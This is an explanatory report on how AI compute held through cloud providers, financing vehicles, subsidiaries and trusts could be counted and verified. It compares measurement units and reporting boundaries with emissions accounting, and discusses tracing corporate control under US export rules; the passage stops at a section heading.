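# Verifiable reporting of AI compute held through cloud providers, subsidiaries and trusts

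## Why no one can read off how much AI compute a company has

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) make up the largest share of these chips. Google and Amazon design their own, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. Verifiable reporting of AI compute means that companies state how much of this capacity they hold or use, in a form others can check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another, and lists the total number of AI chips in use among the things outsiders could verify. That number is hard to establish because the company that uses a chip is often neither its owner nor the company that runs it, and no single record links its user,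 owner and operator.

### One rack and four companies

In a composite example, a financing vehicle borrows money to buy a rack of Nvidia chips in an American data centre. A specialised cloud provider runs the rack, and a larger cloud company rents the capacity and resells it to an AI developer, which runs its models there. Real deals contain similar links. In May 2026, CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC arranged to borrow up to $3.1 billion, partly to buy GPU servers, according to a US securities filing by its parent, the specialised cloud provider CoreWeave (2026). Reuters' *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (2025), which relies on unnamed sources, describes CoreWeave supplying capacity to Google's cloud unit for resale to OpenAI. CoreWeave, Google and OpenAI declined to comment.

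The chain has four roles. The owner holds title to the chips, the operator runs them, a tenant rents them, and the end user's work runs on them. One company can fill several roles, as Google does for many of its TPUs, and a chain can contain more than one tenant.

| Party | Role | What it can normally establish from its own records | What it normally cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financing vehicle | Owner | How many chips it bought, at what price, and who leases them | Whose work runs on them |
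| Specialised cloud provider | Operator | Where the chips stand, whether they are running, who pays for them | Who gets the capacity after its customer resells it |
| Larger cloud company | Tenant | How much it rents in and which customer receives it | Who holds title, and what else that customer rents elsewhere |
| AI developer | End user | What it pays each supplier and what it runs | Who owns the chips, and often which physical chips they are |

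The developer comes closest to knowing its own total, because only it deals with all of its suppliers. An outsider working from suppliers' records can easily get the total wrong. OpenAI had a five-year, $11.9 billion contract directly with CoreWeave and reportedly also got CoreWeave capacity through Google. Anyone totalling OpenAI's share from CoreWeave's customer list would find the direct contract but miss the capacity listed under Google's name.

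The chipmaker is even further removed from the company using the chips. Nvidia stated in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes this to be OpenAI, which is very likely correct, but Nvidia gave neither a name nor a quantity. Lenders may know more. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that when CoreWeave raised the money in March 2026, it pledged both the chips and a customer's contract to use them. The loan file therefore contains evidence of both the hardware and the customer, but it is private.

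### Subsidiaries, financing vehicles and trusts

Each company named in the chain may have another behind it. A subsidiary is a company that another company controls, usually by holding most of its votes. A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company set up for one transaction, here usually to buy chips or data centres and lease them out. An SPV can also be a subsidiary. CoreWeave's borrowing company, for example, is an indirect subsidiary of CoreWeave, so anyone who knows the group's corporate structure can find it.

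Other SPVs are outside the user's corporate group. According to Epoch AI, AI XPV Platform has $34.5 billion of committed debt and buys and owns racks of Google's TPUs, which it leases to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Quartz (2026) reports that a unit of the investment firm Apollo set up the vehicle, and The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026) notes that the loan is not on Anthropic's balance sheet. A search for chips owned by Anthropic's subsidiaries would therefore miss these racks, even though only Anthropic leases them.

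In a trust, trustees hold property or rights for a purpose or for someone else's benefit, which can separate control from ownership. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds shares that carry no claim on profits but allow it to elect directors, who are to make up a majority of the board, while a founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. Whether the trust, the founders or the shareholders "have" Anthropic's compute depends on which of these rights one counts.

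### What a developer's own filing leaves out

Anthropic's share prospectus, or S-1, is a good test of how far disclosure can go under ordinary securities law. The public version, which IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) dates to 26 October 2026, runs to 335 pages and names suppliers and contract values at length. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the prospectus gives no breakdown by chip type and no figure in gigawatts, and leaves the total commitment blank.

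Outside estimates of Anthropic's AI buildout differ. Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got roughly $782–807 billion. A month earlier, Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) used a confidential draft to put the company's plans at $518 billion or more. Both figures can be right, because the larger one mixes guaranteed minimums with ceilings and estimates, and Anthropic has signed new deals since June. Converting either figure into a number of chips requires guessing at prices.

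Some of the missing quantities appear in documents from Anthropic's suppliers. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in the robonomics newsletter's *SpaceX*, describes about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs supplied to Anthropic. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors traced others to a TeraWulf filing (a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky) and to a CoreWeave press release about a deal reported at $6.8 billion, which appears in none of CoreWeave's securities filings. The three suppliers' figures are in different units: GPUs, megawatts and dollars.

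### How far owning and using come apart

Compute can be measured as a stock or a flow. A stock is the number of chips available on a date, and a flow is the work done over a period, counted in operations or chip-hours. A developer that rents 10,000 chips for June and then returns them has a stock of zero on 31 December and a flow of up to 7.2 million chip-hours for the year. SpaceX's 325,000 GPUs are a stock, while Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 is a flow measured in money.

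The best public estimates of AI compute stocks come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that works from company disclosures, analysts' figures and media reports. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of world compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which announced the underlying dataset, gives the share as "over 70%", while an Epoch AI newsletter gives it as about two-thirds, up from roughly 60%. The gap between 71% and two-thirds is about four percentage points. With a world stock of about 20 million H100e, that is about 800,000 H100e, more than the whole fleet that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) was using at the time.

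The estimates of use in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) look quite different. The last column of the table adds what Epoch AI has published on ownership.

| Developer | Estimated use, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Owned by the developer or its parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Very little |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | About 5 million (Google) |
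| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Very little |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | About 2.3 million (Meta) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Most of what it used |

OpenAI has the highest median estimate of compute use, but its interval overlaps so much with Google DeepMind's that their order is uncertain. OpenAI would rank near the bottom of a list of compute owners. Google owns about three times as much compute as DeepMind uses, because it rents much of the rest to customers, including Anthropic, and also runs its search and advertising systems on some of it.

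Even the world total depends on whether it counts chips sold or chips operating. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. The medians for the five developers in the table add up to about 6.1 million, which is 31% of the chips sold, 38% of the larger operating figure and 51% of the smaller. So whether these developers use most of the world's operating AI compute depends on which installation time is assumed.

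The date of a report matters as much. OpenAI's estimated fleet grew from 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. At that pace, a six-month-old report would show about half the true figure.

### Who wants a total, and which one

A verified total would be useful to authorities that enforce export controls, regulators of frontier developers (the companies building the most capable models), competition authorities, and the parties to a possible international agreement on AI, though they would not all want the same number.

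Export control is concerned with how much compute a rival country's companies can use. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of world compute at the end of 2025, but this leaves out both smuggled chips and capacity that those companies rent abroad. It cites one estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024, with wide uncertainty. That is a significant number compared with a Chinese stock of roughly 1 million H100e, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could do much to close the gap with the American cloud companies. It offers no estimate for offshore rental, which cloud providers can see but a count of chips inside China would miss. An export-control total therefore has to count compute by the end user's nationality, wherever the chips are located.

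A regulator of frontier developers would count all the compute each developer can use, whoever owns it. This total, a stock, gives little information about how the developer is using the chips. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it can move capacity between serving customers and training a new model. The regulator also needs a flow, meaning the compute used over a period, to know whether a very large training run took place.

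The main question for competition policy is who could withhold compute from whom. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, cloud providers, distributors and competitors. A chip from SpaceXAI and a chip from AI XPV Platform count the same in a total of what Anthropic uses. A competition authority would weigh them differently, because either side can cancel the SpaceXAI contract on 90 days' notice once an initial period ends in early 2027, while the leases on the TPUs from AI XPV Platform run for five years and end early only on default.

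An international agreement would probably need a total for each country that includes government and military chips, and that total would have to be credible to governments that do not trust each other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could get around an agreement by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. It also expects resistance, because figures on location and capacity can reveal other strategic information.

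These totals can attribute the same hardware to different countries or companies. Suppose a Chinese developer rents a rack in Malaysia from an American cloud company. The rack counts toward China in the export-control total, toward Malaysia in a treaty total based on territory, and toward the American owner in a competition authority's total. All three are correct, but adding them together would count the rack three times.

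### What "verifiable" requires

Verifying a company's total AI compute requires a clear definition of what to count, reports from every party that holds some of it, records that a second party could show to be wrong, and a check that doesn't rely on paperwork.

Unless "compute" is defined, two honest companies will report figures that no one can compare. Cloud companies run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for that computing and books all the revenue, while OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for it and booked 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting and estimates that the choice of accounting method could change its figures by around 10–25%. If a regulator asked both companies for "your compute", their answers could differ by that much.

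A complete count is hard to get mostly because of small companies. If the five largest American owners held 71% of world compute, a scheme that covered only them would leave out about 5.8 million H100e, more than three times OpenAI's estimated use. Chinese companies hold some of that. Much of the rest belongs to specialised clouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and Epoch AI believes there are at least dozens more. A developer that wanted to hide capacity would presumably rent it from these clouds.

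Comparing records can expose a false compute figure only if the records cover the same compute and come from parties with different interests, such as a buyer and a seller who argue over the bill. Anthropic does not have to report how many GPUs it receives from each supplier, so there is no second record to compare with SpaceX's figure of 325,000 GPUs. Comparing CoreWeave's records with those of its own borrowing subsidiary would not help, because the two would file matching numbers whether or not the numbers were true.

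Matching records are not enough to show that reports are complete, even when the companies are unrelated, because both sides of a contract may prefer to leave it out. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting does not replace outside verification, and it favours verifying compute partly because large clusters are physically hard to hide. If the cloud provider and the developer both omit our rack, their records will still match, but the chipmaker will have shipped the rack and it will still be drawing power.

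## Deciding what to count and whose it is

A compute total depends on the unit used to measure the chips and on the reporting boundary, which is the rule for assigning chips to a company. Either one can affect which of two companies appears to have more compute. A company that can choose its own unit and boundary can report a larger total to investors and a smaller one to a regulator without stating anything false.

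### Six units for the same chips

Four of the usual units measure a stock and two measure a flow. In the formulas below, n is the number of chips of one type, r is that type's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, and Σ is the sum over all types.

| Unit | Formula | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count (stock) | Σ n | Treats old and new chips as equal |
| Total processing performance, TPP (stock) | Σ n × r × b, where b is the operation's length in bits | Ignores memory and the links between chips |
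| H100e (stock) | Σ n × r ÷ r of an H100, both at 8 bits | Depends on the choice of 8-bit arithmetic, and ignores memory |
| Megawatts (stock) | Σ n × power per chip | Newer chips do more work per watt |
| Chip-hours (flow) | Σ n × hours | Counts an idle hour like a busy one |
| Operations performed (flow) | Σ n × r × u × seconds, where u is the share of peak speed achieved | Only the parties running the work know u |

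Much of the difficulty in counting compute comes from number format. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. An H100 peaks at about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and half that on 16-bit ones. Total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure, multiplies speed by bit length, so the H100 scores about 15,800 in both formats. A threshold of 12 million TPP therefore equals about 760 H100s.

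H100e instead fixes the number format. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's, and uses the 16-bit rate for chips that cannot work in 8 bits. "Dense" excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. On this measure, Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200, count as about 2.5, based on Epoch AI's figures for a data centre in Abilene, Texas.

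Blackwell chips can also calculate in 4-bit numbers, at about twice their 8-bit speed, and the H100 cannot. For work that tolerates this lower precision, a B200 is as fast as about five H100s, though its H100e and TPP stay the same. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 to China would cut the US advantage in AI compute to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on the scale of Chinese demand and how far developers adopt the 4-bit format.

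The H100e measure also leaves out memory. IFP describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory, so it counts as one H100e. But memory often limits how fast a chip can serve a large model to users, so a fleet of H200s is more capable at this than a fleet of H100s with the same H100e total.

Megawatts are a useful measure because companies disclose them. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's fleet, for example, starts from the power capacity of its data centres. But "power" can mean the chips' rated draw, the draw of all the computing equipment (IT power), or the draw of the whole site, including cooling. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 1,472 watts by dividing the 290 megawatts CoreWeave added in 2024 by the 197,000 GPUs it added that year. This assumes CoreWeave's megawatts mean IT power, which looks sound because a separate estimate from server specifications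 gives 1,454 watts. Ten thousand H100s therefore count as 7 megawatts by rated draw or nearly 15 by IT power, before any cooling.

Converting megawatts back into compute is less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that each B200 needs 2,080 watts, so a megawatt of IT power can run about 1,200 H100e of B200s, compared with 680 H100e if the chips are H100s. At Abilene, which is full of Blackwell chips, it estimates only 864 H100e per megawatt in March 2026. Applying the 1,200 figure to Abilene's megawatts would overstate its compute by almost 40%. Power capacity that was ready before its chips arrived could explain part of the gap.

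### Two fleets that change places

Suppose Firm A has 10,000 H100s and 2,000 B200s, while Firm B has 7,000 B200s. Both firms keep all their chips switched on for a 30-day month, but A's chips average 40% of peak speed and B's 30%.

| Unit | Firm A | Firm B | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 12,000 | 7,000 | A |
| IT power | 18.9 MW | 14.6 MW | A |
| TPP | 237 million | 277 million | B |
| H100e | 15,000 | 17,500 | B |
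| Chip-hours | 8.6 million | 5.0 million | A |
| 8-bit operations performed | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | A |

Firm B has the more capable fleet if a B200 counts as more than two H100s, as it does when measured by 8-bit speed. Firm A still did more computation that month. A reporting threshold of 10,000 chips would cover A but not B, while one of 16,000 H100e would cover B but not A.

It is safest to collect the number of each chip model, because anyone can calculate TPP, H100e and approximate power from those counts, and recalculate them when a new number format becomes common. Nobody can recover the chip counts from an H100e total alone. Measuring how much work the chips did also requires utilisation records.

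### Three answers to "whose is it?"

Under an equity-share rule, each owner counts its percentage of the chips. Under a control rule, the company that directs the operation counts all of them, and under a use rule, the company whose work runs on them does. Suppose a joint venture owned 60% by company X and 40% by company Y has a cluster of 10,000 H100e. X directs the venture, which rents the whole cluster to company Z. X would count 6,000 H100e and Y 4,000 under the equity-share rule, X would count all 10,000 under the control rule, and Z would count all 10,000 under the use rule.

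| Rule | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 6,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Control | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Use | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

Each row adds up to 10,000, so any of the rules works if every company follows the same one. If each company may pick its own, all three can honestly report zero, X by choosing use, Y by choosing control or use, and Z by choosing either rule other than use. They can also report 10,000, 4,000 and 10,000, which adds up to 24,000 for a cluster of 10,000. If Y runs the site under a contract with the venture, a control rule has to specify whether it means control of the company, which assigns all 10,000 to X, or control of the machines, which assigns them to Y. Shareholdings alone do not always settle who controls a company.

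Epoch AI faced the same choice in its ownership data, where it assigns ownership "without strict legal/financial criteria". It attributes all of Colossus 2 to xAI, although xAI owns the data centre jointly with outside investors, and it attributes rented compute to the cloud company. In practice this is closer to a control rule than to equity share. Epoch AI uses a use rule in its separate data on AI developers.

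Equity share is the weakest of the three for most questions about AI. It tracks who profits from the chips, but Y cannot train a model on its 4,000 H100e unless X and Z agree. Control identifies who could sell the chips or refuse to renew Z's lease. Use identifies what Z can build, but a use rule needs a stopping point, because a bank that sends questions to Z's chatbot is also using the cluster in some sense. A workable rule would stop at Z, the company that decides which software runs on the chips.

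### The same choice in emissions accounting

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has dealt with this problem since its first corporate standard in 2001. Companies around the world report emissions under its rules, and the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development convene the partnership. The current edition, from 2004, lets a company set its reporting boundary by equity share, financial control or operational control. Under equity share, the company reports its percentage of each operation's emissions. Under either kind of control, it reports all the emissions of operations it controls and none from the others. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025) quotes the definition of financial control as the ability to direct an operation's financial and operating policies "with a view to gaining economic benefits", which a company can have with less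 than half the shares. It quotes the definition of operational control as the full authority to introduce and implement operating policies at the operation.

Emissions then fall into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 those from indirect sources such as its suppliers (Trellis, *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines*). The scopes overlap between companies by design. Emissions from generating our cluster's electricity are Scope 1 for the power station, Scope 2 for whichever company has the cluster inside its boundary, and Scope 3 for others in the chain. This helps a company see everything it influences, but adding all three scopes across companies counts the same emissions several times. If compute reports listed "owned", "operated" and "used" capacity, adding all three across companies would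 likewise count the same capacity several times.

Leasing is where the emissions rules have worked least well. Under the current standard the owner of a leased asset and the company leasing it may each apply any of the three boundaries, so both can claim the same emissions as their own, or neither. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) record the working group's attempt to fix this, with three options:

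- Option A follows the balance sheet, so a company counts a leased asset if its accounts recognise the lease.
- Option B follows the right to use the asset, whatever the accounts show.
- Option C applies A to companies that report by financial control and B to those that report by operational control.

Several members objected to the balance-sheet test because accounting rules exempt short and low-value leases, so an asset that a company runs every day could drop out of its Scope 1 and 2 emissions. Another pointed out that a company could cut its reported emissions by switching from owning to leasing, without changing its actual emissions. A developer could similarly cut its reported compute by selling its racks to a financing vehicle and leasing them back.

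The group is still split. In the final count, published in August (GHG Protocol, 2026), 16 of 49 members chose Option C, 14 chose A, 11 chose B and 8 abstained. Fewer than thirty members ranked the options at the August meeting, where B received the most first places and C the most last places. A task force is due to bring a proposal to the full group this autumn. AI compute usually has an owner, a lease-holder and a separate end user. When one member asked what happens to assets with this arrangement, the secretariat replied that it would take up such cases once the general approach was clear.

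The minutes contain testimony, but no measurements, on how much a free choice of boundary damages comparability. Members who report under more than one framework describe moving significant emissions between Scope 3 and Scopes 1 and 2 each time the boundary changes, and several expected Option C to give different results for similar leases. Other rule-makers have not agreed on a boundary either. As of late 2025, the EU's climate reporting standard required financial control, while the international IFRS S2 standard let companies choose.

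The draft revision narrows the choice by dropping equity share, which only 2% of the companies publicly disclosing to the platform CDP used in 2023, and recommending financial control, which matches what a company consolidates in its accounts. Where that gives an incomplete picture, companies should separately report the emissions they control only operationally. They may still use operational control alone if they explain why. In December 2025, GHG Protocol expected to publish the new edition by the end of 2027. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) now estimates a consultation draft in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the last quarter of 2028. The delay is mainly because GHG Protocol is merging its rules with those of the International Organization for Standardization.

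A compute standard could borrow the idea of one main boundary plus a separate line for what falls outside it, and would do better to make both compulsory. Companies have been free to choose their boundary for more than twenty years, and thousands have built their reporting around that choice. One member of the working group warned that a substantial change in the treatment of leased assets could discourage companies from using the financial control approach.

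### Capacity that is idle, brief, promised or worn out

A boundary also needs rules about time. The easiest case is capacity that is reserved but unused. If Z has rented 10,000 H100e and runs work on 7,000, it could start using the rest tomorrow. A total of the compute available to Z should therefore include all 10,000, while a total of operations performed should include only the work done. Spare capacity that nobody has reserved counts toward the cloud provider's total.

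It is harder to decide whether to count chips in storage, which have an owner but cannot run. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs in service at the end of 2025, plus 79,000 that it had bought and was storing until power became available. But Epoch's published total for the two is about 520,000, which would leave only 23,000 in storage. Depending on which figure is right, stored chips were between 4% and 14% of CoreWeave's stock. Under a standard that required separate figures for installed and stored chips, nobody would need to guess.

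A short rental, like the one for June in the earlier example, does not appear in a total taken on 31 December. Asking for the highest and average stock during the year, as well as the closing stock, would reveal it with little extra work, since cloud providers bill by time and already have the records. Exempting short leases, as balance-sheet rules do, would be a serious mistake here, because a few months is long enough for a training run.

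Reports should never add contracted future capacity to the total for installed chips. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would buy 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for Abilene, but Epoch AI estimates that about 100,000 Blackwell chips were in place there by September of that year, and the full 400,000 were not in place by April 2026. By that estimate, a total that included the contracted chips would have been about four times the installed number in September 2025. Future capacity is still worth reporting separately, with delivery dates and cancellation terms, because it helps readers estimate how much compute a developer will have in a year.

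Retired chips create the opposite error, because a total built from purchases alone will include more and more chips that no longer run. Epoch AI puts a typical chip's life at three to six years. Estimating how many chips have been retired also takes judgement. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 fleet during 2023, and that it will retire nothing in 2026 because demand for older chips is strong. A chip that leaves one company's total may have been scrapped or moved to another data centre, and only a record of its destination shows which.

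Finally, a group's total can jump when it buys another company, as SpaceX's did when it acquired xAI, even though the number of chips in the world hasn't changed. Companies that report emissions handle this by recalculating their earlier figures. At the August meeting, 24 of 35 members supported recommending recalculation when a change exceeds a set threshold, which could be no higher than 5% of a scope's emissions. Compute reports would need a similar rule for their growth rates to be meaningful.

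### Which rules against gaming carry over

The closest existing proposal covers the compute used to develop one model, not the compute a company holds. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) set out seven principles for laws that apply once a model's development passes a cost or compute threshold. They argue that narrow definitions encourage evasion. For example, DeepSeek-V3's developer reported direct costs below $6 million, which left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which V3 learned. They also criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for guidelines that would let developers leave out repeated calculations and abandoned training branches.

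Some of the seven fit a group's holdings much better than others.

| Principle for a model | Gaming or problem it addresses | Use for a group's holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything the project spent | Moving work into exempt activities | Carries over: count research, test and idle chips too |
| Exempt free, open resources | Tracing costs that nobody can know | Little use, since nobody gives away large clusters |
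| Exempt work done only to reduce risks to society | Penalising safety work | Does not carry over |
| Allow reasonable estimates | Impossible precision | Carries over for power and utilisation, hardly at all for chip counts |
| Require itemised, auditable reports | Hidden exemptions and guesses | Carries over fully |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | Designing a project around one measure | Carries over as two units, such as H100e and megawatts |
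| Update rules regularly | Thresholds that technology overtakes | Carries over, for instance as 4-bit arithmetic spreads |

The safety exemption is the one that should be refused. A developer can show that it spent a certain number of operations testing a model for dangerous abilities, but the same chips can train a new model the next day. If "safety chips" were exempt, a group could reduce its reported total by relabelling other chips as safety chips.

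Two details in the paper matter more for holdings than most of its headline principles. Casper and colleagues define a developer so that it can include several legal entities in formal partnership, which stops them from splitting one project into parts that each stay below the threshold. A compute standard needs the same rule, or a group could spread its rentals across subsidiaries. They also suggest that regulators keep counting an open resource if the same developer released it shortly before a project began, for example within six months. A compute standard could similarly keep counting chips that a group sold shortly before the reporting date and then leased back. The principles are arguments about incentives, and the paper leaves concrete standards to later work, so how well companies could apply the principles is still unknown.

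### A unit and a boundary for each purpose

The choices below of what to count and whose it is depend on what each user of a total needs to find out. All of them can use the same list of chips by model, owner, operator, tenant and location.

| Purpose | Unit | Boundary | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Aggregate TPP | Use, by the nationality of the end user's ultimate parent | TPP is the unit that export law already applies to chips, and an ownership total would miss what foreign companies rent abroad |
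| Judging what a frontier developer could build | H100e, with memory listed separately | Right of use across the whole group, including reserved capacity | Developers rent most of their compute and can put idle chips to work quickly |
| Detecting a very large training run | Operations performed | Use, including formal partners | A stock cannot show whether the chips trained a model or served customers |
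| Competition policy | H100e, with lease lengths and notice periods | Control, with each tenant named beside the supplier | The question is who could withhold compute, and how soon |
| International agreement | Chip count by model, with megawatts as a check | Territory, with owner and operator named | Visiting inspectors can count chips and meter power without seeing what the chips are running |

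## Tracing subsidiaries, financing vehicles and trusts to those who control them

A list of chips by owner, operator and tenant names companies but may not show who controls them. Aivres Systems, a California server maker, changed its name from Inspur Systems after the US Commerce Department blacklisted China's Inspur Group and some of its associated companies in March 2023. According to court filings described in IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*, Aivres is an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, part of the Inspur group. Anyone who adds up compute by group or by country has to find out who controls companies like Aivres.

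### From a company name to a controller

Tracing a subsidiary, financing vehicle or trust to those who control it takes six steps. RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, can serve as an example. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported that it has Chinese owners. Mint's *Nvidia's China link revealed* notes that C4ADS, an American research group, examined corporate filings and ownership records for the investigation.

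1. Identify the legal entity. A brand is not enough. According to Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs*, the chief executive of RiCloud AI's parent also leads a related RiCloud company in California, so at least two companies share the brand. A registration number tells them apart and survives a change of name.
2. Obtain its owners, keeping shares and votes in separate columns, because some shares carry extra votes and others carry none.
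3. Climb to the ultimate parent. This means repeating the second step for every owner that is itself a company, until no other company is in control. Above RiCloud AI is Yuxing InfoTech, which has its headquarters in Shenzhen and its stock-market listing in Hong Kong. If the purpose calls for the beneficial owner, the natural person who finally owns or controls the group, the climb continues through Yuxing's shareholders.
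4. Test for control without a majority. Common signs are a right to appoint directors, an option to buy more shares, a veto over the budget, or a contract to manage the company.
5. Record the date and the evidence for every link. RiCloud AI became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after its creation, so an annual check could easily have missed it. An extract from a company register is usually better evidence than a customer's own statement.
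6. Leave an unresolved link unresolved. The trail may end at a nominee, someone who holds shares for an undisclosed owner. Those chips belong on a separate line, rather than in the total of whichever country the trail reached last. If 90,000 H100e trace to a group and another 10,000 might, the group's total is 90,000 to 100,000.

### Two companies under four tests

Tracing ownership upward produces a diagram of who owns what, but different rules lead to different conclusions from the same diagram. A headquarters test uses the location of the company's own head office, while an ultimate-parent test uses the location of the top company's head office. A 50% test adds up the stakes of all the restricted owners. Accounting control depends on which company must consolidate the business, meaning combine the business's accounts with its own into a single set.

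Suppose a Malaysian company has 10,000 H100e. One blacklisted Chinese company owns 30% of it, another owns 25%, and many small investors outside China own the rest. Together, the two Chinese companies own 55%, but neither has a majority on its own.

Now suppose one blacklisted Chinese company owns 60% of a Singaporean company, which owns 60% of the Malaysian company. The Chinese company's equity share is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, or 3,600 H100e. But it can elect the Singaporean board, which can elect the Malaysian board, so it directs all 10,000 H100e.

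| Test | Owners with 30% and 25% | Chain of two 60% holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Malaysian | Malaysian |
| Ultimate parent | None above the Malaysian company, unless one owner controls it in some other way | The Chinese company |
| 50%, added across owners | Restricted, at 55% | Restricted, because the restriction passes down each majority link |
| Accounting control | Usually nobody, though the 30% owner might have control if the other votes are scattered | The Chinese company consolidates everything |

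Multiplying ownership percentages becomes more misleading about control as the chain gets longer. If someone owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of the next, and so on through five companies, they have about 3.5% of the equity in the last one but still control it.

The 50% test has the opposite weakness in the first case, because the two Chinese owners may be rivals who would never vote together, leaving neither able to direct the cluster. The test also misses an owner who holds 49% and has the right to appoint the board. A headquarters test depends on how "headquarters" is defined, since a company can move its registered head office to Singapore while the same people run it from Beijing.

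The ultimate parent, with step four added, is the best starting point for a compute total. The 50% sum works better as a warning sign, because it is easy to calculate and picks up cases where several owners might be acting together.

### The American 50% rule is on hold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, put the 50% test into law and then suspended it. Its Affiliates Rule covers any company in which firms on the Entity List, BIS's main trade blacklist, hold at least 50%. These holdings can be direct or indirect, and BIS adds them together across owners (Federal Register, 2025). An unlisted company covered by the rule counts as a restricted owner of the next company down. The rule therefore covers the company at the bottom of the chain of two 60% holdings, even though the listed firm's indirect stake is only 36%.

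According to *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (Tewarie, 2025), the restrictions before this rule generally applied only to listed companies and to branches that were not legally distinct from them. A listed company could set up a new subsidiary and buy through it, unless the subsidiary was acting as a front. The Affiliates Rule also sensibly puts the burden of resolving unclear ownership on those who want the sale. An exporter that has reason to know of a listed part-owner must work out the percentage, and if it can't, it needs a licence or an available exception before it can sell. Exporters must still look harder at any significant minority owner with a stake below 50%.

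None of this is currently in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, following a US-China trade agreement. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moves the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. As Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out, BIS has neither withdrawn nor revised the rule, so it will take effect again in January 2027 unless BIS acts again.

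BIS estimated that the first year of suspension would spare exporters 245 licence applications. That is very few for a worldwide rule, perhaps because most exporters would drop a doubtful sale instead of applying.

While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, BIS has to list affiliates by name. In November 2026 it added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* identifies two of the others as Megaspeed's owner, Swiftdata, and a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. If the rule had been in force, listing Swiftdata would also have covered every foreign company in which it held half or more.

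Being on the Entity List restricts trade with a company but does not prove that it committed a crime. In an unusual step, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published a joint statement on their Megaspeed investigation, which began in 2024. The statement announces no charges, as Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes. Megaspeed says it complies with US export restrictions. Another of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, which called the listing a mistake and denied ever diverting restricted chips.

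### Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia and California

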